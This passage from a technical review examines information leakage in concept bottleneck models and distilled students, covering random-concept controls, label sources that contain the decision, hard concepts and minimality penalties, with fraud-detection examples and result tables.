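In June 2026, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed that random concept scores can be enough to recover a network's output exactly. They start from a pretrained network with its own classifier, which corresponds to the teacher here. They give the concept layer random weights and then construct an output layer that returns the teacher's output for every input. The construction depends on three assumptions:

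- The teacher's features lie in a flat subspace with m dimensions, where m may be much smaller than the number of features.
- The teacher's last layer is linear, apart from the softmax that converts its results to probabilities.
- There are at least m concepts, and each score is a random weighted sum of the features, passed through a function that can be inverted.

The logistic function meets the last condition because a logit can always be recovered from a probability. Rounding does not.

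With P for the random weights and σ for the invertible function, the concept scores are c = σ(Pa). The first assumption means that a = Uz, where z contains only m numbers and U is fixed. Inverting σ gives σ⁻¹(c) = PUz, a set of linear equations, one per concept, in m unknowns. Because the weights are random, the equations have a unique solution with probability 1. Solving them for z, multiplying by U to get the features back and applying the teacher's last layer W_g gives the output layer:

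h(c) = softmax(W_g U (PU)⁺ σ⁻¹(c))

The symbol ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, the matrix that solves the equations.

A small example shows what this does to an explanation. Let a fraud teacher have two features, a₁ and a₂, and the logit 2a₁ − a₂. The concept layer has two arbitrary rows of weights, which someone has labelled with familiar concepts:

- "suspicious device": logit = a₁ + 2a₂
- "good customer history": logit = 3a₁ + a₂

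Three payments then get these scores:

| a₁ | a₂ | "Suspicious device" | "Good customer history" | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.38 |

Subtracting the first concept's logit from the second's gives (3a₁ + a₂) − (a₁ + 2a₂) = 2a₁ − a₂, which is the teacher's logit. An output layer with a weight of −1 on the device and +1 on the history therefore matches the teacher on every possible payment. For the first payment, the concept logits are 0.2 and 1.6, their difference is 1.4, and the student's score is 0.80. Training the output layer on enough of the teacher's scores would produce the same weights, without any change to the concept layer.

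Fidelity is perfect, but the explanation is nonsense because the weights make a suspicious device evidence against fraud and a good history evidence for it. The match also depends on the exact concept scores. After rounding, both concepts are present in the first and third payments, although the teacher scores one at 0.80 and the other at 0.38.

The global variant of DiConStruct, in which concepts point only to the score, also computes its output from a weighted sum of concept logits. Its small number of concepts is its main protection against this kind of match. If the features vary equally in m uncorrelated directions, the best linear output layer on K < m random concepts explains, on average, a fraction K/m of the variance in the teacher's logit. For six concepts and 60 directions, that is 10%. Random matching is therefore mainly a problem for systems with large concept lists. Real fraud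 concepts can explain more of this variance than random ones, partly for the legitimate reason that they are related to fraud.

The features of real networks probably lie near a curved surface instead of a flat subspace. For this case, Schmalwasser and colleagues use a version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about how well random projections preserve distances between points. The number of projections needed grows linearly with the dimension of the surface but only logarithmically with the number of features. A few random concepts per dimension may therefore still preserve most of the information. However, the output layer generally has to be non-linear to recover it, and there is no simple formula for the solution.

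### Controls with random concepts

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested random concept layers on four image data sets, including a bird data set and CIFAR-100. They trained only the output layer, on true labels. As they added concepts, accuracy approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck, and the original features became easier to reconstruct from the concept scores. Models with concepts from common sources, such as lists written by a language model, were only slightly more accurate than models with random layers of the same size.

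A distilled student needs the same control. Its fidelity should be compared with that of a student with the same number of random concepts and an output layer trained the same way. If the two are about equal, high fidelity is not evidence that the meaning of the concepts matters. A clear advantage for the real concepts is encouraging but doesn't rule out leakage, since their scores might match the teacher better because they leak more.

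Another control keeps the concept scores and replaces the output layer. Schmalwasser and colleagues used synthetic pictures of objects whose shape, colour and texture determine their class. They trained a concept layer on abstract patterns that looked quite different from these pictures, so it transferred badly and was only 77% accurate on the concepts. A trained output layer still classified almost every picture correctly from the concept scores, while one that applied the true rule linking concepts to classes was right for only 21%. The trained layer had learned to use whatever the scores responded to, so its high accuracy did not reveal that the scores no longer matched their concept names.

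Accurate concepts do not prevent leakage either. When a concept layer trained on the right pictures made no errors, the rule-based output layer was also fully accurate. But the trained output layer still used leaked information, according to a leakage measure that was 0.56 for the trained output layer and is 0 by definition for the rule.

### A non-linear concept encoder

To stop the layers from merging, Tapli and colleagues give CBM-Suite a concept encoder made of two linear layers with a ReLU between them, an operation that replaces negative values with 0. This lowers accuracy, and distillation from the linear teacher recovers some of the loss. On ImageNet100, where the teacher is 91.30% accurate, the students' accuracies in percent are as follows:

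| Concept encoder | Without distillation | With distillation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 87.96 | 90.37 | 2.41 |
| Non-linear | 82.27 | 85.56 | 3.29 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 85.47 for the last student.)

The distilled linear student's accuracy is within a point of the teacher's, as expected, because the student can become a copy of the teacher. The remaining gap may come from the penalty that keeps most output-layer weights small, or from limits on what the concept scores preserve. Comparing accuracy alone would favor the linear student, even though its accuracy hardly depends on whether its concepts are words or random strings.

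Tapli and colleagues finish training the encoder before distillation, using only the squared error between its scores and the vision-language model's. Distillation doesn't change these scores, so the gain of 3.29 points must come from the output layer using them better. The accuracy figures can't show whether it makes better use of the concepts or of the other information in the scores.

When Tapli and colleagues replaced the relevant concepts with random strings, the non-linear student lost about 25 points of accuracy, while the linear one lost almost nothing. The choice of concepts therefore matters more for the non-linear student. But the non-linear student in this test was the distilled one, so it still reached about 60% accuracy with meaningless concepts, on a task where guessing gives 1%.

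The structure of the encoder helps to explain why so much remains. If U and V are the weights of its two layers, the student computes

W_f V · ReLU(U a)

W_f and V are again consecutive linear layers, so they merge as before, and the student is a linear classifier on the units in the middle of the encoder. It can no longer copy the teacher just by merging its layers, because those units were trained to predict concept scores and may have lost some of the information the teacher uses. A poor concept list makes the units less useful, but they still respond to the image.

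Tapli and colleagues ran this control with only one vision-language model, SAIL. With two others, CLIP and SigLIP, the distilled student reached 89.16% and 90.12%, much closer to the teacher. This could mean that those models measure the concepts better, or that their scores contain more information about things other than the concepts. Repeating the random-string test with CLIP and SigLIP would help distinguish these explanations.

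They also propose a check that needs no training. For each image, they take the 100 concepts with the highest scores, convert those scores to proportions and calculate the entropy. Low entropy means a few concepts stand out, and the maximum is 4.61, when all 100 scores are equal. With SAIL, the average was 3.66 for relevant concepts, 4.50 for Roman-law terms and 4.57 for random strings. With CLIP, the values were 4.479 for relevant concepts and 4.480 for Roman-law terms, so the check could not distinguish them. The check also measures how well a list suits the images, not how much the scores leak.

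### Concepts chosen by the teacher

AnyBottle, which Stammer and colleagues published in October 2026, uses the teacher to choose the concepts. It begins with a pool of 8,192 patterns for images and records how strongly each pattern responds to each training image. In every round, it fits the responses of the patterns chosen so far to the teacher's outputs by least squares. The part of the outputs that the fit misses is the residual R. Each candidate pattern j then gets the score

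s_j = ‖c_jᵀR‖ / ‖c_j‖

where c_j lists the pattern's responses to all the images, and the double bars denote the length of a vector. The pattern with the highest score joins the list. After the first round, AnyBottle considers only patterns that respond to parts of an image that influence the teacher but not yet the student. It stops when the student is about as accurate as the teacher or further patterns no longer help.

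AnyBottle computes each pattern's responses once, before the first round, so choosing a pattern does not change the information it carries about the teacher. But the procedure favours patterns that carry a lot of this information, including information unrelated to the pattern's name.

AnyBottle can favor a leaky pattern over an accurate one, as the four-score student shows. Its teacher blocked the first and third payments and approved the second and fourth, so in the first round, R is +0.5, −0.5, +0.5, −0.5. A pattern that correctly indicates whether the device is suspicious has the responses 1, 1, 0, 0, and its s_j is 0. A leaky version with the responses 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 has an s_j of 0.08, so AnyBottle would choose it instead. With thousands of candidates, the chosen patterns could leak considerably more than the average pattern in the pool, even if no gradient from the teacher reached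 them.

Stammer and colleagues argue that leakage in AnyBottle is "bounded" because each pattern gives a single non-negative number instead of a vector. This limit is weaker than it sounds, since the four-score student leaked the teacher's whole decision through a single number per payment.

By contrast, optionally tuning the pool to preserve the teacher's output does change the responses. Stammer and colleagues used the tuned pool for their main results but also tested the original. As another control, they also report results with random patterns. In each cell of the table, the first number is how many patterns the student used. The second is the student's accuracy minus the teacher's, in percentage points, with every class counted equally.

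| Images | Chosen by the teacher, tuned pool | Chosen at random | Chosen by the teacher, original pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 varied classes (Imagenette) | 34 / +0.3 | 185 / +0.2 | 81 / −0.1 |
| 10 dog breeds | 37 / −1.8 | 129 / −1.4 | 36 / −1.4 |
| 15 machines | 110 / +0.3 | 265 / +0.4 | 182 / +0.4 |
| 20 animals and machines | 76 / −0.3 | 150 / −0.9 | 58 / −0.5 |
| 102 flowers | 166 / +1.1 | 231 / +1.0 | 404 / −1.9 |
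| 7 types of skin lesion | 447 / −2.2 | 428 / −11.7 | 358 / −12.4 |

On the first five data sets, students with randomly chosen patterns were about as accurate as those with patterns chosen by the teacher but needed more patterns, so the teacher's guidance mainly reduced the number of patterns needed. It also made the patterns more consistent, meaning that the images each pattern responded to most strongly were more alike. Randomly chosen patterns are a milder control than random strings, because even a randomly chosen pattern may respond to something recognisable.

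On the skin lesions, by contrast, only the combination of tuning and guided choice brought the student close to the teacher, and tuning alone accounts for about 10 points. Tuning may have helped because the original pool, which came from general photographs, lacked the patterns needed for skin, or because it adjusted existing patterns to carry more of the teacher's diagnosis. A dermatologist told that a photograph shows "thin dark body hairs on pale skin", one of the names in this set, would want to know which explanation is right. The consistency measure can't settle this because it covers only the strongest responses, and leakage can be present in all of them.

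None of these figures measures fidelity, since AnyBottle trains its final output layer on true labels. Two models can be equally accurate and make different mistakes. In one test on sentences from biomedical abstracts, the teacher was a language model that did little better than guessing. The student was 15.9 points more accurate, so it must have disagreed with the teacher often.

Stammer and colleagues warn that AnyBottle selects concepts for agreement with the teacher, whether or not the teacher is right. If a teacher recognised dangerous lesions by the ruler that doctors tend to place beside them, a pattern for rulers would reduce the residual, and AnyBottle could add it to the list. If the pattern were correctly named, this would not be leakage, and the explanation would reveal the teacher's shortcut. Stammer and colleagues expect a short list to make such shortcuts easier to find.

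That depends on the names, which an automated system assigns after the patterns have been chosen. In Imagenette, it named one pattern as a fuel nozzle or a car's filler inlet, but several of the images that activate the pattern seem to show a chainsaw handle, and chainsaws are one of the dataset's ten classes. Stammer and colleagues recommend that people check the names before using such a model for important decisions.

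## Concept labels that already contain the decision

Freezing the concept predictor keeps out the teacher's influence only if the concept labels are also free of it. Those labels often come from another model, because few organisations can pay people to label hundreds of thousands of examples. If that model had access to the decision, or makes the same errors as the teacher, the student can leak even without receiving any gradient from the teacher, and no change to the student's architecture prevents this.

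### How the fraud payments got their labels

Fraud analysts labelled 2,643 payments for the ConceptDistil experiment. Bento and colleagues used 1,934 of them to train random forests (models that average the predictions of many decision trees), 203 to choose the forests' settings and 506 for testing. The forests then estimated the probability of each concept for about 460,000 payments, and the student's concept network learned from these estimates.

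The forests had more information than the student. Besides the payment data, they received the fraud rules that each payment had triggered and the analysts' manual decisions, which the retailer recorded during or after the original fraud decision. These fields probably help to predict the concepts. Among the hand-labelled payments, high-speed ordering occurred in 19.8% of fraudulent payments and 8.5% of legitimate ones, and a suspicious email occurred in 30.2% and 18.9%, respectively. If analysts mostly rejected the fraudulent payments, their decisions alone would improve a guess about either concept.

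The student may have learned to predict "suspicious email" partly from other analysts' rejections of similar payments. The explanation can then become circular, as in DiConStruct's local variant.

Bento and colleagues did not test whether information about the historical decision passed into the labels. That decision also differs from the score that the student explains. The retailer's existing fraud system and analysts made the decision, whereas the score comes from teachers that the researchers trained themselves. Information about the decision is therefore teacher leakage only to the extent that it also predicts the teacher's score. Some overlap is likely because both depend on the same payment data.

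### A labeller that falls back on the decision

Suppose analysts reject payments from suspicious devices more often than other payments, and the forests learn this pattern. When the evidence about a device is unclear, the forests use the past decision instead. The table shows four equally common groups of unclear cases, in which the analysts rejected large orders and approved small ones, whatever the device.

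| Order | Past decision | Device | Label without the past decision | Label with the past decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| large | reject | suspicious | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| large | reject | harmless | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| small | approve | suspicious | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| small | approve | harmless | 0.5 | 0.3 |

In these payments, the decision doesn't indicate whether the device is suspicious, so 0.5 is the right label for all of them. A forest could learn this exception with enough data, but at the rate the analysts found, only about 230 of the 1,934 training payments would have a suspicious device, and there would be even fewer unclear cases.

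The student does not receive the past decision, but it can reproduce the last column exactly from the order size it receives. Even if its concept network trains only on these labels and is then frozen, it will predict 0.7 for the large orders and 0.3 for the small ones. If the teacher also blocks large orders and approves small ones, the device prediction fully reveals the teacher's decision. Teacher leakage in these payments is then 1 bit, compared with 0 for a student trained on the labels in the fourth column. If the teacher agrees with the past decision in only 80% of each group, the leakage is 0.28 bits. Rounding the predictions to 1, 1, 0 and 0 does not remove the leakage, because they still follow the size of the order.

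Concept AUC does not detect the problem. It is 0.5 in these payments when measured against the device's true state, the same as for a student that always predicts 0.5. The excess over a concept-only model is 0, because that model learns from the same labels. If C in the leakage formula stands for the forests' labels instead of the true concept, the leakage is also 0, because the predictions add no information beyond those labels.

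### Errors that cancel out

Now suppose the analysts had phoned each customer before deciding, and nothing in the payment data predicted how the call would go. Some large orders would have a label of 0.7 and others 0.3, with nothing in the student's inputs to distinguish them. If the two labels were equally common, the student's best prediction for every large order would be their average, 0.5, which would not depend on the analysts' decision.

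Bento and colleagues' results are consistent with some cancelling of this kind. On the 506 test payments, the forests had an average concept AUC of 75.72%, while the concept network trained on their labels reached 78.12% with fewer input fields. Bento and colleagues attribute the improvement to the larger number of training payments. More payments help a student average out errors it cannot predict, but they also help it learn the predictable ones, so the improvement is not evidence that the labels do not contain the decision.

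Schmalwasser and colleagues derived a general condition for this in June 2026. It applies to a linear concept layer on top of a frozen network, where c is the true concept, c̃ the label from another model and aⱼ one of the network's features:

E[(c̃ − c) · aⱼ] = 0 for every feature j

E denotes the average over all inputs. Training on c̃ ends when the remaining prediction errors, multiplied by any feature, average 0. The same solution is best for the true concepts only if the label errors also average 0 when multiplied by any feature. In the table they do not, because the labels are on average 0.2 too high for large orders and 0.2 too low for small ones. The errors therefore depend on order size, which the student can use as a feature. In the version with phone calls, the average label error is 0 for both sizes.

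To test the effect of label errors, Schmalwasser and colleagues reused the synthetic pictures from their test with abstract patterns. They trained some concept layers on true labels with 25% flipped at random, and others on labels from three vision models. CLIP and DINOv3 score how well an image matches a text, while Grounding DINO detects objects that fit a description. All figures are percentages.

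| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained output layer | Class accuracy, true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, 25% flipped | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| CLIP | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| DINOv3 | 58 | 100 | 78 |
| Grounding DINO | 85 | 100 | 4 |

Guessing the class would be right about 3% of the time. As in the earlier test, the trained output layer is almost always right, even when the concept labels are systematically wrong.

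Grounding DINO often failed to detect concepts that were present. Each picture lacks most of the concepts on the list, which probably explains how the concept layer could be 85% accurate and still be nearly useless as input to the true rule.

Schmalwasser and colleagues also measured how strongly the label errors correlate with the network's features. The average correlation was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, whereas randomly flipped labels showed no such pattern. The errors of all three models also correlated with the features on bird photographs. Grounding DINO does slightly better than the other two by this measure, despite the 4% in the table. The correlation does not depend on the size of the errors, so it is informative only alongside the accuracy of the labels.

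Random errors can still do harm. If 25% of labels flip, the average label is 0.75 where the concept is present and 0.25 where it is absent. A soft prediction trained on them moves towards the middle, although the rounded answer stays correct. In *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025), random flips significantly lowered both concept AUC and task accuracy in CBMs trained with binary cross-entropy, on every data set but one. A likely reason for the difference is that a large network has more capacity than a single linear layer to memorise individual wrong labels.

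None of these experiments involved a teacher's scores. A systematic label error becomes teacher leakage if the feature that causes it also affects the teacher. Suppose a labeller marks "boat" wherever there is water, and the teacher uses water to recognise harbours. The student's "boat" prediction then carries information about the teacher's harbour score beyond what the presence of a boat provides.

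### Vision-language models that know the class

Some labelling methods tell the labeller the correct class. In a 2025 study of concept quality, Debole and colleagues compared a CBM trained on human concept labels with four models that relied on vision-language models. For one of these, called Naïve, they asked LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, whether each concept was present. The prompt began by stating the image's true class.

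The experiments used three data sets. In Shapes3d, which contains computer-generated scenes, the class is whether the object is a red pill shape. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the class is the person's gender, so the prompt gave the gender before asking about concepts such as a moustache. The third set contains photographs of 200 bird species. The table shows leakage averaged over five runs, using the LEAK measure, which ranges from 0 to 1.

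| Model | Source of the concept labels or scores | Shapes3d | CelebA | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | people | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Naïve | LLaVA, with the class in the prompt | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| LaBo | CLIP | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Label-free CBM | CLIP | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| VLG-CBM | Grounding DINO | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

On CelebA, the model whose labeller was given the gender has almost the maximum leakage. LLaVA may have answered partly from the stated gender, but Debole and colleagues did not repeat the labelling without the class, so the cause is uncertain. On the other two data sets, the same prompt produced less leakage than human labels did. In Shapes3d, LLaVA's labels were too inaccurate to carry much information of any kind. Only 13% of the concepts it reported were present, and it found only 13% of the concepts that were present. In the bird data set, the species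 is a legitimate clue to the concepts, since birds of one species share most of their markings.

Leakage can also be high when the labeller never receives the class. On Shapes3d, CLIP's concept labels had a precision of about 32% and a recall of about 30%. Label-free CBM still had an F1 score of 0.96 for the class, close to the 0.99 of the CBM trained on human labels, but its average concept AUC was 0.31, compared with 0.99. (An AUC below 0.5 is worse than guessing, so the published values may come from a different measure.) Debole and colleagues trained all five models on true class labels, without a teacher.

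In *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024), the class can enter the concept labels less obviously. A language model first lists visual features for each class. Grounding DINO then searches each training image only for the features listed for its true class, and every other concept gets the label 0. Suppose two bird species both have black eyes, but the language model lists "black eye" for only one of them. The label will be 0 for every bird of the other species, so a concept predictor that learns these labels well must learn to tell the species apart. Debole and colleagues gave all their models the same fixed list of concepts, so this mechanism may not explain the 0.92 on CelebA.

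In a distilled model, the same problem would arise if the labeller received the teacher's predicted class instead of the true one. The concept labels would then contain the teacher's decision, even when it was wrong.

### Keeping the decision out of the labels

The most direct precaution is to withhold from the labeller everything recorded during or after the decision. For the fraud forests, this means the manual decisions and rule triggers, and for a vision-language model, the class name and any class-dependent list of concepts. Withholding these fields may make the labels less accurate, a loss to weigh against the risk of a circular explanation. It also doesn't remove errors that the labeller shares with the teacher for other reasons.

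A small set of expert labels can replace some of the lost information. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) predicts each concept with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the answer for a new image, and the uncertainty of that estimate, from similar images with known answers. Similarity is measured in a vision-language model's internal representation. The Gaussian process learns from expert concept labels and does not receive the class. Even with labels for only 1% of the images, it predicted concepts more accurately than methods that relied on the vision-language model's own labels. The paper evaluates accuracy, calibration and how far concepts encode one another, but not leakage about the class. Some leakage remains possible because the representation contains information about the class.

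When a labeller takes the decision as an input, changing only that input shows how much the labels depend on it. The fraud forests could label each payment twice, once with the manual decision set to "approve" and once with it set to "reject", and LLaVA could answer the same question with a different class in the prompt. This test needs no expert labels, but it is harder to apply to rule triggers, which depend on the payment itself.

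The evaluation also needs concept labels from experts who have not seen the outcome, the past decision or the teacher's score. Bento and colleagues do not say whether the analysts who labelled the test payments knew what had happened to each one. If they knew, the test labels could have the same fault as the training labels. Blind labels can serve as C in the leakage formula. The concept-only baseline should also learn from labels made without the decision, because otherwise subtracting the baseline cancels out the leakage.

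Blind labelling is expensive, and a random sample may contain few payments whose labels depend on the decision. Experts could start with the payments whose labels changed most when the forests received a different decision. Leakage measured on these payments would not represent all payments, but it would show whether the student had learned the labeller's dependence on the decision.

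## Methods that limit what a concept score can carry

A student can leak even if its concept labels are clean, because a soft prediction can carry more information than a yes or no. In the four-score example, the difference between 0.8 and 0.9 encoded the teacher's decision. Since 2022, researchers have tried to prevent such leakage by rounding the predictions, penalising any extra information in them, simplifying the output layer, or limiting which part of the input a prediction can depend on. Most of this work used true labels, and only two of the methods below learned from a teacher's scores.

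### Rounded concepts

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez proposed hard CBMs in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022). The output layer of a hard CBM receives only a 0 or a 1 for each concept.

Rounding also blocks the distillation gradient. A small change to a prediction of 0.7 leaves the rounded answer at 1, so the student's score does not change and the slope is zero. To train both parts jointly, developers have to replace this slope with an approximation, which lets the gradient through again.

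A rounded prediction can reveal something beyond the true concept only by being wrong. This gives an upper limit on its leakage, where e is the share of wrong answers:

I(T; Ĉ | C) ≤ −e · log₂(e) − (1 − e) · log₂(1 − e)

Someone who knows the true concept is uncertain only about whether the rounded prediction is wrong, and the right-hand side is the entropy of that event. At a 1% error rate, a concept can leak at most 0.08 bits, and at 5%, at most 0.29 bits. Concept accuracy can miss soft leakage completely, but it does limit leakage once the predictions are hard. The limit is loose when concepts are difficult to predict. DiConStruct's concept accuracy on the fraud data was about 82%, which would allow 0.68 bits per concept. Six concepts could then carry about 4 bits, more than the 1 bit needed to encode a decision to block or approve.

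Rounding creates a new problem when concepts depend on one another. If suspicious emails and suspicious devices nearly always occur together, and a payment gives weak evidence about both, two separately rounded predictions can easily contradict each other. The autoregressive variant from the same 2022 paper predicts the concepts in sequence, taking earlier answers into account. A "present" for the email makes a "present" for the device more likely. The device prediction therefore partly reflects the email, which is a deliberate form of leakage between concepts.

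*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) compares the autoregressive variant with a standard CBM. On two sets of artificial scenes, MPI3D and Shapes3D, the models had to identify an object's shape from concepts that say little about it, such as its colour and size. All the models predicted the concepts perfectly. The standard CBM still identified 99.9% of the shapes in MPI3D and 100% in Shapes3D, while the autoregressive model identified 24.2% and 29.7%. Most of the standard model's accuracy must therefore have come from leakage.

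The autoregressive model's scores still contained the extra information before rounding. The researchers measured how much the unrounded scores revealed about other properties of the scene, such as the object's position. On MPI3D, the scores removed 28.2% of the uncertainty about those properties, compared with 28.1% for the standard CBM. Rounding only kept this information from the output layer, so an explanation that shows an analyst the unrounded score would still leak it.

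Rounding usually lowers accuracy. Ragkousis and Parbhoo trained bird classifiers with only 45 of the usual 112 concepts and a decision tree as the output layer. The hard model was 46.5% accurate, while a sequential model that used the same concept network but kept soft scores was 55.6% accurate. Rounding may not explain the whole gap, because the hard model's tree was trained on true concepts and the sequential model's tree on predicted ones.

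None of these experiments used a teacher.

### Averaging rounded votes

A rounded answer doesn't show how confident the model was. In 2022, Lockhart and colleagues tried to restore this information without leakage by using Monte-Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a network, normally only during training. If it stays on when the network makes predictions, repeated runs on the same input give slightly different results. The researchers rounded the result of each run and used the share of runs that gave "present" as the concept score.

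The table compares this score with three alternatives by the percentage of labels a simple classifier predicted correctly from each. In all four tests, the true concepts are of little or no use for predicting the label.

| Test | One rounded answer | Share of rounded votes | Average of soft scores | One soft score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate clusters | 49.5 | 49.7 | 83.7 | 85.6 |
| Odd or even digits, two digits missing | 50.5 | 50.2 | 64.9 | 67.3 |
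| Clusters that overlap slightly | 48.6 | 59.5 | 99.8 | 99.5 |
| Clusters that overlap completely | 51.9 | 95.2 | 99.3 | 99.7 |

On the first two tests, the votes are no more useful than a single rounded answer, so this leakage is gone. Averaging soft scores removes hardly any of it, so it is the rounding in each run, not the dropout, that removes the leakage.

The last test is harder to interpret. Points with one of the two labels lie where "concept present" and "concept absent" overlap, so their position doesn't show whether the concept is present. The votes are split for these points, which reveals their label. Lockhart and colleagues regard this as a legitimate use of uncertainty, but it is leakage under the conditional formula because the score predicts a label that the true concept does not.

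A distilled student could exploit the same property. If training moved the payments that the teacher blocks closer to the point where the votes split, a device might get 60% of the votes on a blocked payment and 95% on an approved one. The rounding in each run would stop an exact gradient from producing this shift. Lockhart and colleagues avoided the issue by training the concept network separately, using only true labels.

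### A penalty on everything except the concept

Almudévar and colleagues trace leakage to a gap in the usual training objective. The concept loss makes each score sufficient, meaning the concept can be recovered from it, but does not require the score to be minimal, meaning free of other information about the input. A score could therefore encode the entire payment and still satisfy the loss.

Let Z be the number the model computes for a concept, similar to a logit. Z is minimal if it reveals nothing about the input X to someone who already knows the concept C:

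I(Z; X | C) = 0

The paper's setting has no teacher, but the condition also applies to distillation. The student computes Z from the payment, so Z can contain information about the teacher's score T only by containing information about the payment. Therefore I(Z; T | C) ≤ I(Z; X | C), and a minimal score has no teacher leakage.

The researchers cannot compute I(Z; X | C) directly, so they derive a penalty that is never smaller:

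1. The model adds random noise to each score, so a payment x has a whole distribution of possible scores, p(z | x). The quantity I(Z; X | C) is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between p(z | x) and p(z | c), the distribution for all payments with the same concept value.
2. Since p(z | c) is unknown, they replace it with a distribution of their choice, q(z | c). This raises the average by the divergence between p(z | c) and q(z | c), which cannot be negative, so the new average is an upper limit.
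3. They make p(z | x) and q(z | c) normal distributions with a variance of 1. The first has its centre at the network's output f(x), and the second at a fixed target g(c), which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The divergence between two such distributions is half the squared distance between their centres.

The penalty for each concept is therefore

½ · [f(x) − g(c)]²

Training adds this penalty, weighted by γ, to the output loss and the concept loss. The penalty restricts scores that the concept loss hardly restricts. When the logit in the earlier example doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, the penalty rises from 1.3 to 19.2.

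Suppose a student gives suspicious devices an f(x) of 3.5 when the teacher blocks the payment and 2.5 when it approves. The penalty is 0.125 in both cases, so the noisy score can carry at most 0.18 bits of information about the decision. This limit depends on the noise, because an analyst who saw f(x) itself would know the decision exactly.

The penalty also cannot remove leakage that comes from uncertainty about the concept. If p is the true probability of the concept for a given payment, the average penalty is lowest at

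f(x) = 3 · (2p − 1)

A device with obvious signs of tampering and a p of 0.9 gets a score of 2.4, while one with faint signs and a p of 0.7 gets 1.2. If the teacher responds to the same signs, this difference carries information about the teacher's decision, and a larger γ does not prevent that. A very heavy penalty makes the student's concept predictor behave like a concept-only model, so it removes only the leakage beyond what a concept-only model would have.

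The published results fit this analysis. In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of uncertainty about other properties of the image that the concept scores remove, and the second is the percentage accuracy on the task.

| Images | Standard CBM | Low γ | Medium γ | High γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1 / 99.9 | 10.7 / 92.7 | 6.7 / 46.0 | 0.0 / 24.9 |
| Shapes3D | 18.1 / 100.0 | 2.5 / 100.0 | 0.2 / 32.2 | 0.0 / 30.1 |
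| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 18.5 / 73.8 | 18.0 / 72.4 | 18.1 / 70.8 | 17.6 / 70.5 |
| Birds | 3.8 / 77.6 | 3.4 / 78.3 | 2.8 / 77.4 | 2.4 / 73.5 |
| Animals | 1.4 / 91.1 | 1.0 / 90.6 | 0.9 / 90.1 | 0.7 / 88.7 |

The extra information disappears completely only on the two artificial data sets, where the models predict every concept correctly. On CIFAR-10, concept accuracy is about 85%, and even the heaviest penalty removes almost none of it. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is difficult on varied images and suggest that the capacity of the underlying network matters.

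The result for Shapes3D at low γ shows that the measure can miss leakage. The scores reveal almost nothing about the other properties, but the model still identifies every shape. The concepts alone would allow an accuracy of only about 30%, so the scores must still encode the shape itself. A light penalty seems to remove information that does not help reduce the output loss and leave information that does. In distillation, the information that helps is the teacher's score, so a developer would have to measure leakage about that score specifically.

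At high γ, the penalty lowers concept accuracy by only 0.5 points on both the birds and the animals, and not at all on CIFAR-10. It also makes interventions more reliable. When the researchers corrected many concepts in a standard CBM, its error sometimes rose. Models with a low or medium γ gave the best results unless nearly all the concepts were corrected. In these models, a correction sets the score to 3 or −3, the values used in training. Standard CBMs instead use percentiles of past scores, as DiConStruct does.

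The developer still has to choose the weight γ. Almudévar and colleagues suggest using indirect measures such as the Oracle Impurity Score, because labels for the unwanted information are unavailable in practice. Distillation is an exception, since the teacher's score is available for every payment. Nobody appears to have tried the method in that setting.

### Output layers that cannot use the detail

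Another method leaves the concept predictions unchanged and restricts the layer that uses them. In *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used no trained output layer. They asked GPT-4 for five visible parts of each class and six descriptions of each part, such as "pointed" for a beak. A fixed table records which descriptions belong to which class, and each class's score is the sum of the predictions for its descriptions. A concept shared by two classes adds the same amount to both scores, so Sun and colleagues conclude that only concepts unique to one class can separate them, and that this eliminates leakage from soft scores.

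This argument applies to the output layer but not to the concept predictor, which the class loss also trains. Because the sums are fixed, training can reduce that loss only by changing the concept predictions. In distillation, this could contaminate them in the same way as ConceptDistil's restrictive output layer.

Another problem is that the concept labels depend on the class, as in VLG-CBM. Each training image gets labels only from the descriptions listed for its true class, and CLIP picks the two that best fit each part.

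On photographs of birds, the model was 85.98% accurate, compared with 86.41% for a classifier that used the image features directly. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 70.11% and 70.10%. Such small gaps suggest that the concept scores carried information beyond the concepts.

To test for leakage, Sun and colleagues removed the most important concepts step by step, assuming that a model without leakage should lose accuracy quickly. With the top 10% removed, a control model with random concepts still reached about 90% accuracy on a data set of 102 flower types and about 20% on CIFAR-100. Their own model lost accuracy faster than any other they tested. But a fast drop shows only that accuracy depends on a few concepts, which could be the ones that encode the class. The experiments also used true labels rather than teacher predictions.

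Decision trees restrict the output layer without fixing it in advance. Ragkousis and Parbhoo's method for measuring leakage in each leaf also works as a classifier. Its main tree uses rounded concepts, and users can see the further splits on soft predictions, so they can stop at the prediction from rounded concepts.

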